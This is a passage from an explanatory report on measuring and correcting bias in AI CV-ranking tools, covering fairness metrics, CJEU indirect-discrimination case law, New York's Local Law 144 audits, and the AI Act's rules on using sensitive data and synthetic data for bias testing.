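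Calibration means that a given score indicates the same likelihood of being qualified in every group. If 80% of the men who score 90 are qualified, 80% of the women who score 90 should be too. Without calibration, recruiters who treat equal scores equally would underrate one group.

A ranker can be calibrated and still fail on equal opportunity. For example, a ranker might give 100 men and 100 women either a high or a low score. In both groups, 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are qualified, so the scores are calibrated. If 50 men but only 20 women score high, and the chain shortlists those 70 people, it shortlists 40 of the 50 qualified men (80%) but only 16 of the 32 qualified women (50%).

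In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) say this conflict arises when the groups contain different shares of qualified people and the ranker can't perfectly tell who is qualified. Both conditions are common in hiring.

### Why "hired" does not mean "qualified"

The last two measures depend on knowing who was qualified, but an employer's files record only whom recruiters interviewed and hired. Weerts and colleagues call this kind of mismatch measurement bias. It distorts bias tests as well as a ranker's training data.

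Testing against such records can hide the bias the test should find. Suppose the chain's recruiters used to reject half of all qualified women. A ranker that copied their decisions perfectly would select everyone recorded as qualified, in both groups, and would get a perfect result on equal opportunity.

Job performance is a better measure, but the chain knows it only for the people it hired, and managers' ratings can be prejudiced too. The chain could instead ask several experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, with names and other signs of group membership removed. This is slow, and the assessors may share prejudices about career breaks, but their judgement doesn't depend on what the ranker or the original recruiter decided.

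Data alone can't show how much of a gap comes from bad measurement and how much from real inequality, for instance in access to management training. Weerts and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims measurement bias to support the claim with outside evidence. The field experiments with paired applications provide some of this evidence for hiring, but they show discrimination in a labour market, not in one chain's records.

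### Chance and small groups

Even a fair process produces some gap by luck. The usual check divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and p is the overall rate, 264 out of 1,000 or 26.4%. The result is 0.09 / 0.0285, or about 3.2. Statisticians commonly treat values above 1.96 as significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, fewer than two times in a thousand.

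A gap can have a high z-statistic without being important. With 60,000 men and 40,000 women, selection rates of 30% and 29% would give a z of about 3.4, higher than in the chain's case, although the gap is only one percentage point. A useful report therefore gives the size of the gap as well as its significance.

Small groups have the opposite problem. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants have Turkish names and 4 of them reach the shortlist, a selection rate of 20%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 8% to 42%. The rate for the other 980 applicants is 26.5%. We can't tell from these figures whether the ranker selects applicants with Turkish names at less than a third of that rate or heavily favours them.

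The ratio is just as unstable. It is 0.75 with four people on the shortlist and 0.94 with five, so a single decision could make an alarming result look reassuring.

Intersecting groups are smaller still. If eight of the twenty are women and one of them gets through, the interval for their success rate runs from about 2% to 47%. A tester that splits applicants by sex, origin and age will have many groups of this size. It will also get false alarms, because at the usual 5% level about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if the ranker treats everyone alike.

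The firm can get a larger sample by combining data from several years or several customers, but this mixes different jobs and different versions of the ranker. It can also run as many artificial CVs through the tool as it likes, though the results don't show what happened to real applicants.

### What counts as a particular disadvantage

EU equality law judges indirect discrimination without using any of these formulas. The court first looks for a "particular disadvantage" and then asks whether the employer can justify it. Under the European Court of Justice's *Villar Laiz* (2019), a case about Spanish pensions for part-time workers, one way to establish the disadvantage is to prove that a rule harms "a significantly greater proportion" of one sex. The Court left the national court to decide whether the figures were good enough.

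The fullest discussion of statistics is in the European Court of Justice's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). In 1985, the British government introduced a rule that employees could claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. That year, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. Two dismissed women argued that anything more than a minimal difference should be enough if the statistics were reliable. The British government wanted to require a marked difference, and the European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance.

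The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition, and thought that these figures did not, on their face, show this. But it added that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. National courts must also check that the figures cover enough people and don't just reflect a temporary fluctuation.

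The chain's gap of 9 points is only slightly larger than the 8.5 points that did not persuade the Court, but its ratio of 0.70 looks much worse than the 0.89 in that case. Comparing the people who lost out makes the British two-year rule look worse instead, because women were 38% more likely than men to fall short of it and 13% more likely to miss the chain's shortlist. The Court compared the shares of men and women who met the condition. On that comparison, Ines's lawyer would quote the ratio and the chain's lawyer would quote the difference.

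The older wording may also be stricter than today's law. In *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law*, Kogovšek Šalamon (2026), a vice-president of Slovenia's Constitutional Court, notes that the directives now refer to a "particular disadvantage" where earlier legislation required a substantially higher proportion. Kogovšek Šalamon sees no clear guidance from the Court of Justice on what figures the current test requires, but thinks a detailed statistical analysis may not always be necessary. According to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, the courts don't appear to have set a strict threshold.

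A modest gap can count for more when the employer's system is opaque. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned on average 6.85% less than men at the same employer, and the pay system was so opaque that they couldn't tell why. The Court made the employer prove that it had not discriminated. Ines could argue that an unexplained hiring score is like an opaque pay supplement. The analogy is good, although *Danfoss* compared existing employees, and applicants differ more from one another than employees on the same grade do.

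The chain would probably have to explain a gap with a z-statistic of 3.2 and a ratio of 0.70, especially if the gap appeared year after year. But no lawyer could promise Ines that result from the numbers alone.

### Whom to compare

The choice of comparison group can create or remove a gap. Suppose the chain's 1,000 applicants were applying for two kinds of job.

| Job | Men who applied | Men on the shortlist | Women who applied | Women on the shortlist |
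|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store manager | 450 | 162 (36%) | 150 | 54 (36%) |
| Office manager | 150 | 18 (12%) | 250 | 30 (12%) |
| Total | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 84 (21%) |

Within each job, men and women did equally well. The overall gap arises because proportionally more women than men applied for the job with the shorter shortlist. A claim that the ranker scored women lower than men for the same job would therefore fail on these figures, although a claim based only on the totals would look strong. Totals can also hide a gap in one job when good results in another offset it.

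EU law generally compares the people to whom the disputed rule applies. In *Indirect sex discrimination in employment*, a report for the European Commission, Mulder (2021) explains that the pool should include everyone the measure affects, not only people in a similar situation, because a neutral rule causes harm through the differences in people's situations. For the career-gap rule, the natural pool is everyone whose CV the ranker scored for the same kind of job. Counting only applicants with unbroken experience, as the chain might want to do, would remove most of the disadvantaged women from the comparison.

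A claimant often can't get figures for that pool. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher who had worked at the Medical University of Vienna on eleven fixed-term contracts, challenged an Austrian law that let universities keep part-time staff on such contracts for longer than full-time staff. She argued that the law mainly harmed women, but she had no access to statistics on the university staff it covered. The Court of Justice held in 2019 (C-274/18) that she could use figures for part-time workers in Austria as a whole to establish a presumption of discrimination (Kager, 2020, *An undefined number of consecutive fixed-term contracts*).

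This helps Ines, who relies on public statistics on career breaks. Kager approves of the ruling because the rules on proof are meant to ease the claimant's burden. The chain could still respond with data on its own applicants, if the data showed that the men and women had similar career gaps.

A claimant doesn't always need statistics. Mulder notes that the directives and the Court also accept reasoning about a rule's likely effects, which can help when the numbers are missing or too small to be significant. For the eight women with Turkish names, a lawyer could argue from the content of a rule, such as a deduction for foreign qualifications. Mulder warns that such reasoning can reinforce stereotypes. If the statistics do show a disadvantage, the claimant doesn't have to explain its cause, which matters a great deal when the cause lies somewhere inside a language model.

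### Justifying the gap

Once the claimant has established a presumption, the chain can still win by showing that the practice is justified, meaning that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. In *Bilka* (1986), which concerned a department store's pension scheme, the Court of Justice required the measure to meet a real need of the business.

Suppose the chain defends the deduction for career gaps by saying that store managers need recent experience, which is a legitimate aim. To show that the deduction is appropriate, the chain would need some evidence that managers who had taken a break perform worse. In *Seymour-Smith* the European Court of Justice held that "mere generalisations" about a rule's benefits were not enough. The court was addressing a government, but a vendor's assurance that its scores "predict success" deserves no more trust.

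Necessity is harder to prove. Mulder explains that an employer's method is not necessary if another would serve the same aim with less harm to women. The chain could instead count total years of experience and ignore breaks of under three years, or give returning managers a week's training. Saving money alone is not enough, because protection against discrimination would then depend on how well the company was doing.

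This test is harder to apply to a ranker that nobody can fully explain. The chain would have to defend the whole ranking by showing that the scores predict good work and that no comparable tool would do so with a smaller gap. If the software firm had tested a second version that was equally accurate and shortlisted more women, the firm's own technical documentation could defeat the chain's defence. This gives firms a reason not to look for alternatives, but without looking they can't easily show that there were none.

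### The American four-fifths guideline

A bias report for the American market may use a fixed threshold for the ratio. US federal agencies adopted a guideline in 1978 under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the American term for a disproportionate effect on a group. The chain's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. Twelve more women on the shortlist would raise it to exactly 0.80.

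The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb for enforcement. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small. With a ratio of 0.80, the chain would meet the guideline but still have a gap of 6 points and a z-statistic of about 2.1, which chance doesn't easily explain.

The four-fifths rule has no legal force in the EU. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still face a claim, since a smaller gap can be enough under *Seymour-Smith* if it persists, and a ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove discrimination. A provider may still use 0.80 as one of the thresholds that the AI Act requires it to set in advance, because the Act names no metric. It would have to explain why a number from American enforcement policy suits the applicants and jobs it tested.

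### New York's experience with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest working example of a law that makes employers measure hiring bias. The city enacted it in 2021, and its requirements have applied since July 2023. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

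The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

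For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which means the two rates are equal. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. A sensible audit would measure the gap at the cut-off that recruiters use.

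The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Two auditors could therefore measure different things at the same employer. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits conducted under the law and found problems with the data requirements, the range of groups and the impact ratios. They work for Eticas, which has its own software for these audits, so they know the current rules well and have a commercial interest in better ones.

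*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. The number is hard to interpret because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ignores the law. The published results are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, since employers with bad ratios have the most reason not to publish.

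The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective", and mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

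The Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, explains part of the failure. The department struggled to identify breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations.

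For the EU, New York's experience is a warning more about enforcement than about metrics. New York required a fixed formula, an independent auditor and publication, but these rules produced little public evidence because nobody reliably checked who was using a tool. The AI Act requires providers to register their products, so authorities will at least have a list to start from. But a European equivalent of those nineteen audits would normally stay in the provider's files.

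### May a provider correct scores by group?

If the firm finds the 9-point gap and wants to close it, the quickest method is to use different cut-offs for men and women. Suppose applicants currently need a score of 70. The firm could lower the cut-off for women to 66, which would put 120 of them, or 30%, on the shortlist. A woman with 67 points would then be shortlisted, while a man with 68 would not. Lawyers disagree about whether corrections of this general kind are positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, or a way to avoid discriminating.

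Some see a lower cut-off for women as positive action and compare it to a quota. The lower cut-off treats a man less favourably because of his sex, which is direct discrimination unless the rules on positive action allow it. The directives permit member states to adopt positive action measures but don't require them to, so whether a private employer may use one also depends on national law.

The Court of Justice allows employers to favour women in appointments only within narrow limits, which Weerts and colleagues set out. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically gave a post to the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still considered each candidate individually and could choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that allowed a university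 to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

By that standard, the separate cut-off would almost certainly fail, since it applies automatically and passes over people with higher scores. A tie-break might survive if the firm treated scores within a few points of each other as equal, had recruiters prefer the under-represented sex within that band, and let them depart from the preference for an individual candidate. It is uncertain whether a judge would accept 67 and 70 as "equal", because the scores look more precise than they are.

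Weerts and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the scores were neutral to begin with. If the ranker learned from prejudiced decisions and therefore underrates women by about four points, the woman with 67 is the stronger candidate, and correcting her score removes a preference the man already had rather than giving her one. On this view, most work to repair biased data or unequal accuracy falls under the duty not to discriminate, and the strict case law on quotas shouldn't apply to it.

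They find support in a 2023 Dutch decision. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures. The decision is suggestive at most, because it concerns dating, and the Court's case law on merit is much stricter for jobs.

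The second view is more persuasive where the firm can prove the fault, but equalising selection rates doesn't prove it. Part of the 9-point gap may come from prejudice in the records and part from real differences in experience, so a correction that removes the whole gap may go further than repairing the fault and become preferential treatment. Even Weerts and colleagues think that adding points directly for group membership would be hard to defend, and that an automatic correction aimed only at equal rates could correct too much.

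The firm has safer options. It could drop the deduction for career gaps or replace past interviews as the training target, and neither change would treat any applicant differently because of sex. It could also give women's CVs more weight during training, so that the ranker learns to assess them more accurately without using an applicant's sex when it scores her. The midpoint method that Karvonen and Marks used is also easier to defend than separate cut-offs, because it applies the same operation to everyone. Any of these options may leave part of the gap in place, which the chain would then have to justify.

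## When may sensitive personal data be used to test for bias?

The supermarket chain can usually work out how many women applied, but its files rarely record ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation. To compare applicants by any of these, a tester has to ask them for this information, estimate it or get it from someone else, and the GDPR in principle forbids all three.

Software still needs to be tested for bias when it doesn't use sensitive data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) adapts an example from a real Dutch audit. A government agency looks for fraud among students with grants, using only their type of education, their age and how far they live from their parents. None of these reveals ethnic origin, but together they may predict it, and the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual origin. The real auditors,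 who had no such data, tested groups that equality law doesn't protect. This can give a first impression of bias but gives little information about a specific ethnic group. The same problem arises when a CV ranker uses postcodes, schools and hobbies.

### Which characteristics does the ban cover?

Sex and age are the only characteristics protected by the EU's equality directives that fall outside the special categories of personal data. Disability falls within them because it counts as health data. The chain needs only an ordinary legal ground to compare men with women, but it must tell applicants how it uses their data and may not collect more than it needs. The stricter rules apply if it wants to know how women of Turkish origin fare, because that comparison uses data on ethnic origin.

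The special categories also include political opinions and trade-union membership. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that lawmakers did not want to allow the use of sensitive data against every possible bias, and mentions union membership. In hiring, though, a ranking system that marked down former union officials would affect a fundamental right, so the Act's permission could cover a test for that bias. The firm would find it harder to show that the test required recording every applicant's union membership.

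The GDPR's own exceptions rarely help. An applicant can give explicit consent, but it must be freely given, and someone who wants a job may not feel able to refuse. Most other possible exceptions require a law that allows the processing, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed it for correcting bias in AI. Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR permits such a law for reasons of substantial public interest if it is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and provides specific safeguards.

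Article 4a of the AI Act is meant to be that law. Recital 9 of the AI Omnibus describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest because they protect people from harms such as discrimination. It presents the strict conditions as the way to comply with Article 9(2)(g).

### The six conditions

Under Article 4a(1), the provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary for the bias detection and correction that Article 10(2)(f) and (g) requires. The provider must meet all six conditions in the table.

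| Condition | What it requires | What this means for the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The firm considers other data first |
| (b) | Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | The firm replaces names with codes and stores applicants' origin where the live ranker can't read it |
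| (c) | Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | A few named testers can open the file, and the firm logs each time they do |
| (d) | No transfer to other parties and no access for them | The firm may not pass the file to its customers |
| (e) | Deletion once the firm has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The firm sets an end date before it collects anything |
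| (f) | Records of why the data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do | The firm writes down which gap it was looking for and what else it considered |

The use of sensitive data must also be "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets this phrase in light of the Court of Justice's data protection judgments, which require a measure to have a precisely defined aim and to be the least intrusive one that works. "Checking the ranker for bias" would probably be too vague an aim. A better one would be to find out whether the ranker shortlists fewer applicants of Turkish origin for store-manager jobs in Germany.

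Van Bekkum also suggests that a provider can often test a sample instead of everyone. This works well for large groups but helps less with small ones. Suppose one applicant in twenty belongs to a minority, and the ranker selects 20% of both groups. To rule out a gap of five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, the firm would need to know the origin of about 5,200 applicants, only 260 of them from the minority. A sample of 500 would be less intrusive but would include only about 25 people from the minority. That is too few to rule out a gap that size, so collecting sensitive data for the test would be hard to call necessary.

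The firm may not use the data for anything else. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that a company would break both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and later used them for marketing.

### How the permission came to cover employers

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained an earlier version of this permission, which required "appropriate" safeguards such as pseudonymisation or encryption. The text, quoted in the Dutch paper *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), allowed providers to use sensitive data for "monitoring" bias as well as detecting and correcting it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that only providers of high-risk systems could use the permission, and that it did not let data brokers collect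 sensitive data on a provider's behalf.

In May 2023 the European Parliament proposed most of the present conditions. According to slides published by CNIL (2023), Parliament wanted providers to use anonymised or synthetic data in principle, and otherwise to pseudonymise the sensitive data, keep it from third parties and document why they needed it. The legislators included similar conditions in Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act but left out the word "monitoring". Van Bekkum sees the omission as a deliberate choice to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

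Van Bekkum's main criticism of Article 10(5) was that it left out the deployer. A company in Greece whose hiring tool is used by an employer in the Netherlands can't remove the tool's discriminatory effects without knowing how the employer uses it. The dating app Breeze had to correct its algorithm but couldn't rely on Article 10(5) at all, because dating apps are not high-risk.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which would cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The proposal would also weaken the legal standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk providers, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the wider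 scope in principle, since undetected bias can harm more people than testing for it does. But they wanted to restore strict necessity and, for systems that are not high-risk, to allow the use of sensitive data only where the risks are sufficiently serious. They also asked for examples of such systems.

The legislators took up much of this advice. The strict necessity requirement had returned by February 2026, in the recitals of the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and the final Article 4a applies it to everyone. Recital 9 now gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences. The Council also predicted in its draft that makers and users of lower-risk systems would need the permission less often, but the legislators dropped that sentence. In its place is only the general limit in Article 4a(2), which restricts the permission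 to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A hiring gap between ethnic groups would easily qualify.

The supermarket chain may therefore use sensitive data to test its ranker, on the same conditions as the software firm, and so may the maker of a recruitment tool that is exempt from the high-risk class. The permission already applies, although the duty in Article 10 begins only in December 2027. The legislators wrote in recital 9 that they wanted providers to be able to prepare. Even if no ranker is legally high-risk until then, Article 4a(2) also covers providers of "other AI systems".

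The new paragraph also weakens van Bekkum's conclusion that Article 10 lets a provider use sensitive data only to examine its data sets, not to look for bias in the finished model or its use. Article 4a(2) doesn't refer to Article 10 or to data sets. If van Bekkum's narrow reading were still right, the chain could use sensitive data to test the ranker's actual shortlists, but the firm that built the ranker could not. The legislators probably didn't want that, which is a good reason to read the provider's permission more broadly.

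### The employer's weaker legal ground

Article 4a lifts the ban on using sensitive data, but Article 6 of the GDPR separately requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. For providers, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, because Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires them to examine their data for bias. That argument will be strong from December 2027, when the obligation starts to apply. Until then, providers may need another ground.

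An employer can't use this argument even after 2027, since Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to test. The equality directives forbid discrimination but don't require anyone to collect data about it, so they offer an employer little more support. A private employer will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the applicants' interests. Van Bekkum accepts that protecting fundamental rights is a legitimate interest. But applicants must be able to object, and if too many do, the remaining data may no longer represent the group.

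The EDPB and EDPS warned that the word "may" in the proposed Article 4a(2) would cause legal uncertainty, and asked the legislators to state clearly whether they meant to impose a duty. The legislators answered that they did not, which left employers with a less secure legal ground for processing sensitive data than a duty would have given them.

The two bodies also stressed that data protection authorities would be the first to supervise processing under Article 4a. Those authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for misusing sensitive data. This is more than the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching the duties on bias, so cautious employers have another reason not to test.

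### Can a permission be a quality criterion?

The amended Article 10(1) requires a high-risk system's data sets to meet "the quality criteria" in Article 10(2) to (4) "and in Article 4a(1)". This is odd because Article 4a(1) grants a permission, which would not normally be called a criterion. The original Article 10(1) had the same flaw, as it listed the old paragraph 5 among the criteria.

Article 10(1) is more sensibly read as making the six conditions quality criteria once a provider uses sensitive data. On this reading, if the firm forgot to delete its file on applicants' origin, it would breach Article 10 as well as the GDPR. Read literally, Article 10(1) might seem to require sensitive data in every data set, but that can't be right because Article 4a(1) allows their use only exceptionally.

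*It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness and equality law in the AI Act, describes the old Article 10(5) as giving providers a right, which they could normally decline to use. But the permission comes close to a duty when a provider has good reason to suspect, for example, that its ranker disadvantages applicants of Turkish origin, and can confirm this only with sensitive data. From December 2027, Article 10(2)(f) will require the provider to examine that bias, and it can no longer argue that the GDPR prevents it from doing so. The sentence that rules out any obligation applies only to Article 4a(2), so it doesn't protect the provider of a high-risk system.

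### Outside auditors and shared data

Condition (d) forbids access by "other parties", which the Act doesn't define. The GDPR uses the term "third party" and excludes from it companies that process data on someone else's instructions. If the two terms mean the same thing, the firm could hire an auditor to process the data on its instructions, or keep the file on a rented server. It could do neither if the legislators chose different words on purpose. This stricter reading fits the wording better, but it would stop many small firms from testing because they don't run their own servers.

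An auditor can avoid the problem by writing the test program, having the firm's staff run it on the file, and seeing only the totals for each group. Totals for groups of several hundred reveal nothing about any individual, but totals for a group of one would reveal that applicant's result. The auditor also has to trust that the firm ran the program on the complete file, and an outside audit is largely meant to avoid relying on such trust.

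The same condition affects how the software firm and the employer can divide the testing. If the chain asks applicants about their ethnic origin, it must not send the answers to the firm. But the firm can send the scores to the chain, which can match them with the answers and return only the totals. If twenty employers each had fifteen applicants from a minority and collected the data using the same definitions, the firm could get results for 300 people this way.

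Van Bekkum thinks such cooperation could itself count as a safeguard. Another suggestion is that a trusted body that already holds the information, such as a national statistics office, could supply it to the provider in anonymised form. That would spare applicants another questionnaire, but the chain would first have to tell the statistics office who the applicants are so that it could match them to its records.

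### Deletion and repeated tests

The firm retrains its software every three months, so a single test is of limited use. But condition (e) prevents the firm from reusing one file of applicants' ethnic origin to test every later version. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For the next version, it may have to collect data from new applicants and show again that it needs the data.

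The condition doesn't specify when a bias counts as corrected. The firm needs the data again to check whether its correction worked, so requiring deletion before that check would make little sense. If the test finds no bias to correct, only the retention period limits storage. The firm must choose a period no longer than the test requires, and would struggle to justify keeping the file in case a future version of the system turned out worse.

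Deletion also removes evidence. If an applicant sues two years later, the firm may have its report and the totals but not the records behind them, so a court's expert couldn't repeat the analysis. The legislators had a good reason to accept this loss: a list of applicants by religion or sexual orientation would be dangerous if it leaked, and the risk grows the longer the firm keeps it. The firm can reduce the problem by keeping its test program, the version of the ranker it tested and detailed totals, none of which needs to identify anyone.

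### Asking, borrowing or guessing

None of these rules tells a tester how to get the data. The table compares four sources.

| Source | Accuracy | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey of applicants | Good for those who answer | Applicants may not feel free to refuse, so consent is a weak basis |
| Data donation, in which volunteers supply CVs and personal details | Good for the donors, who may differ from real applicants | Consent is easier to defend, because donors aren't seeking a job from the tester |
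| Inference from names | Often wrong about individuals | The tester creates sensitive data that applicants never gave |
| Official statistics by area | Weak, because applicants may differ from their neighbours | Few, unless the tester uses them to label individuals |

A survey can distort the measured gap if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the ranker shortlists 30% of the majority and 20% of a minority, and the chain asks about origin only after telling applicants the outcome. If 60% of the shortlisted applicants reply but only 30% of the rejected ones, the gap of 10 percentage points will look like one of about 13. Asking at the time of application avoids this, but some applicants will fear that recruiters will see their answers. The chain should therefore keep the survey separate from the application and explain who can read it.

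Donated CVs can show how the ranker scores people from different groups, but not what happened to the chain's own applicants. They suit a provider better than an employer, because the provider needs to test the tool before anyone applies through it.

Inferring ethnic origin from names costs little and doesn't require applicants' cooperation, but its errors usually hide some of the bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are of Turkish origin, and the selection rate is 20% for them and 30% for everyone else. A program recognises 80 of the 100 from their names and wrongly labels 45 of the other applicants as Turkish. If its errors are unrelated to the applicants' scores, the selection rate is 23.6% for the people it labels as Turkish and 29.8% for the rest. The measured gap is 6.2 percentage points instead of 10. A firm that wanted a reassuring result would therefore have no reason to look for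 a more accurate program.

Names are more useful if the tester suspects that the name itself affects the ranking, since that effect doesn't depend on the applicant's actual origin. They are much less useful for finding the effect of a rule about foreign qualifications or career gaps.

Guessing a sensitive characteristic doesn't avoid the ban on sensitive data either. The Court of Justice held in 2022 (C-184/20) that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic is itself sensitive. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and van Bekkum cites a 2017 judgment in which the Court held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin. A surname alone would therefore not be enough. Scholars disagree about whether people should state their own ethnic origin or a tester should apply fixed criteria, and van Bekkum found no established best practice.

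The United Kingdom's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this kind of guessing in recruitment tools that searched for, screened and selected candidates. It audited companies that develop or provide such tools, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024, and made 296 recommendations, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* mentions some tools that used candidates' predicted gender, ethnicity or age to look for people who might make a workforce more diverse.

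Several providers also monitored bias using predicted characteristics, usually gender and ethnicity. They often predicted these from the candidate's name, sometimes from other parts of the application, and added them to the candidate's existing data. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes this finding. Some tools also let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The ICO (2024) treated both practices as unfair processing and told the providers that used predictions to collect accurate information instead.

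The British audits have no legal force in the EU, and they predate Article 4a. But the ICO's objection to guessing also applies under the EU's GDPR, which requires fairness and accuracy too. Asking people is the better default for an employer. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* project page notes that accurate sensitive data remain hard to get, and that methods for protecting privacy during bias analysis need more research.

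### The separate reform of the GDPR

The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR in a proposal called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, so the present rules still apply.

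The most controversial changes concern the use of personal data to train AI. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the governments' position would make more personal data available for training, at the expense of privacy. The campaign group noyb called the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Even if the governments prevail, permission to train a model on personal data would not obviously allow an employer to record its applicants' religion for a bias test. If the definition of personal data stays as it is, a file that lists applicants by code is still personal data for a chain that can match the codes to names.

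## Does the Act favour synthetic data for bias testing, and can such data do the job?

A software firm that wants to test its CV ranker for ethnic bias must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would work. Article 4a(1)(a) allows it to use special categories of personal data only if bias testing "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". Synthetic data are artificially generated records, such as invented applicants, used in place of records of real people. Anonymised data are real records with anything that could identify a person removed.

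### An order of preference

Commentators often say the Act encourages synthetic data. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) says the Act "explicitly recommends" synthetic data as a primary option for avoiding personal data in bias testing. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025), a report on a panel discussion, goes further, describing synthetic data as a method the Act suggests for training AI.

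Article 4a restricts the use of special categories of personal data for detecting and correcting bias, not for training in general. These categories come last in the order of preference, after all "other data", which include even ordinary personal data such as applicants' postcodes. The Article doesn't require the use of synthetic data or rank the types of "other data", so synthetic data have no priority over anonymised data.

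Under Article 4a(1)(a), a firm may not record applicants' ethnic origin if synthetic data would answer its question. The provision has no effect on a firm that compares men with women, because sex is not a special category. The GDPR's general rule against using more personal data than necessary still applies to that comparison, and could favour synthetic data if they worked as well as real data.

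### The sandbox rule in Article 59

The Act mentions synthetic data again in its rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are testing programmes set up by a public authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 59* page, a provider in a sandbox may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only if it can't effectively meet the requirements for high-risk systems with "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data". This condition covers all personal data, so reusing applicants' sex or work history needs the same justification as reusing their ethnic origin.

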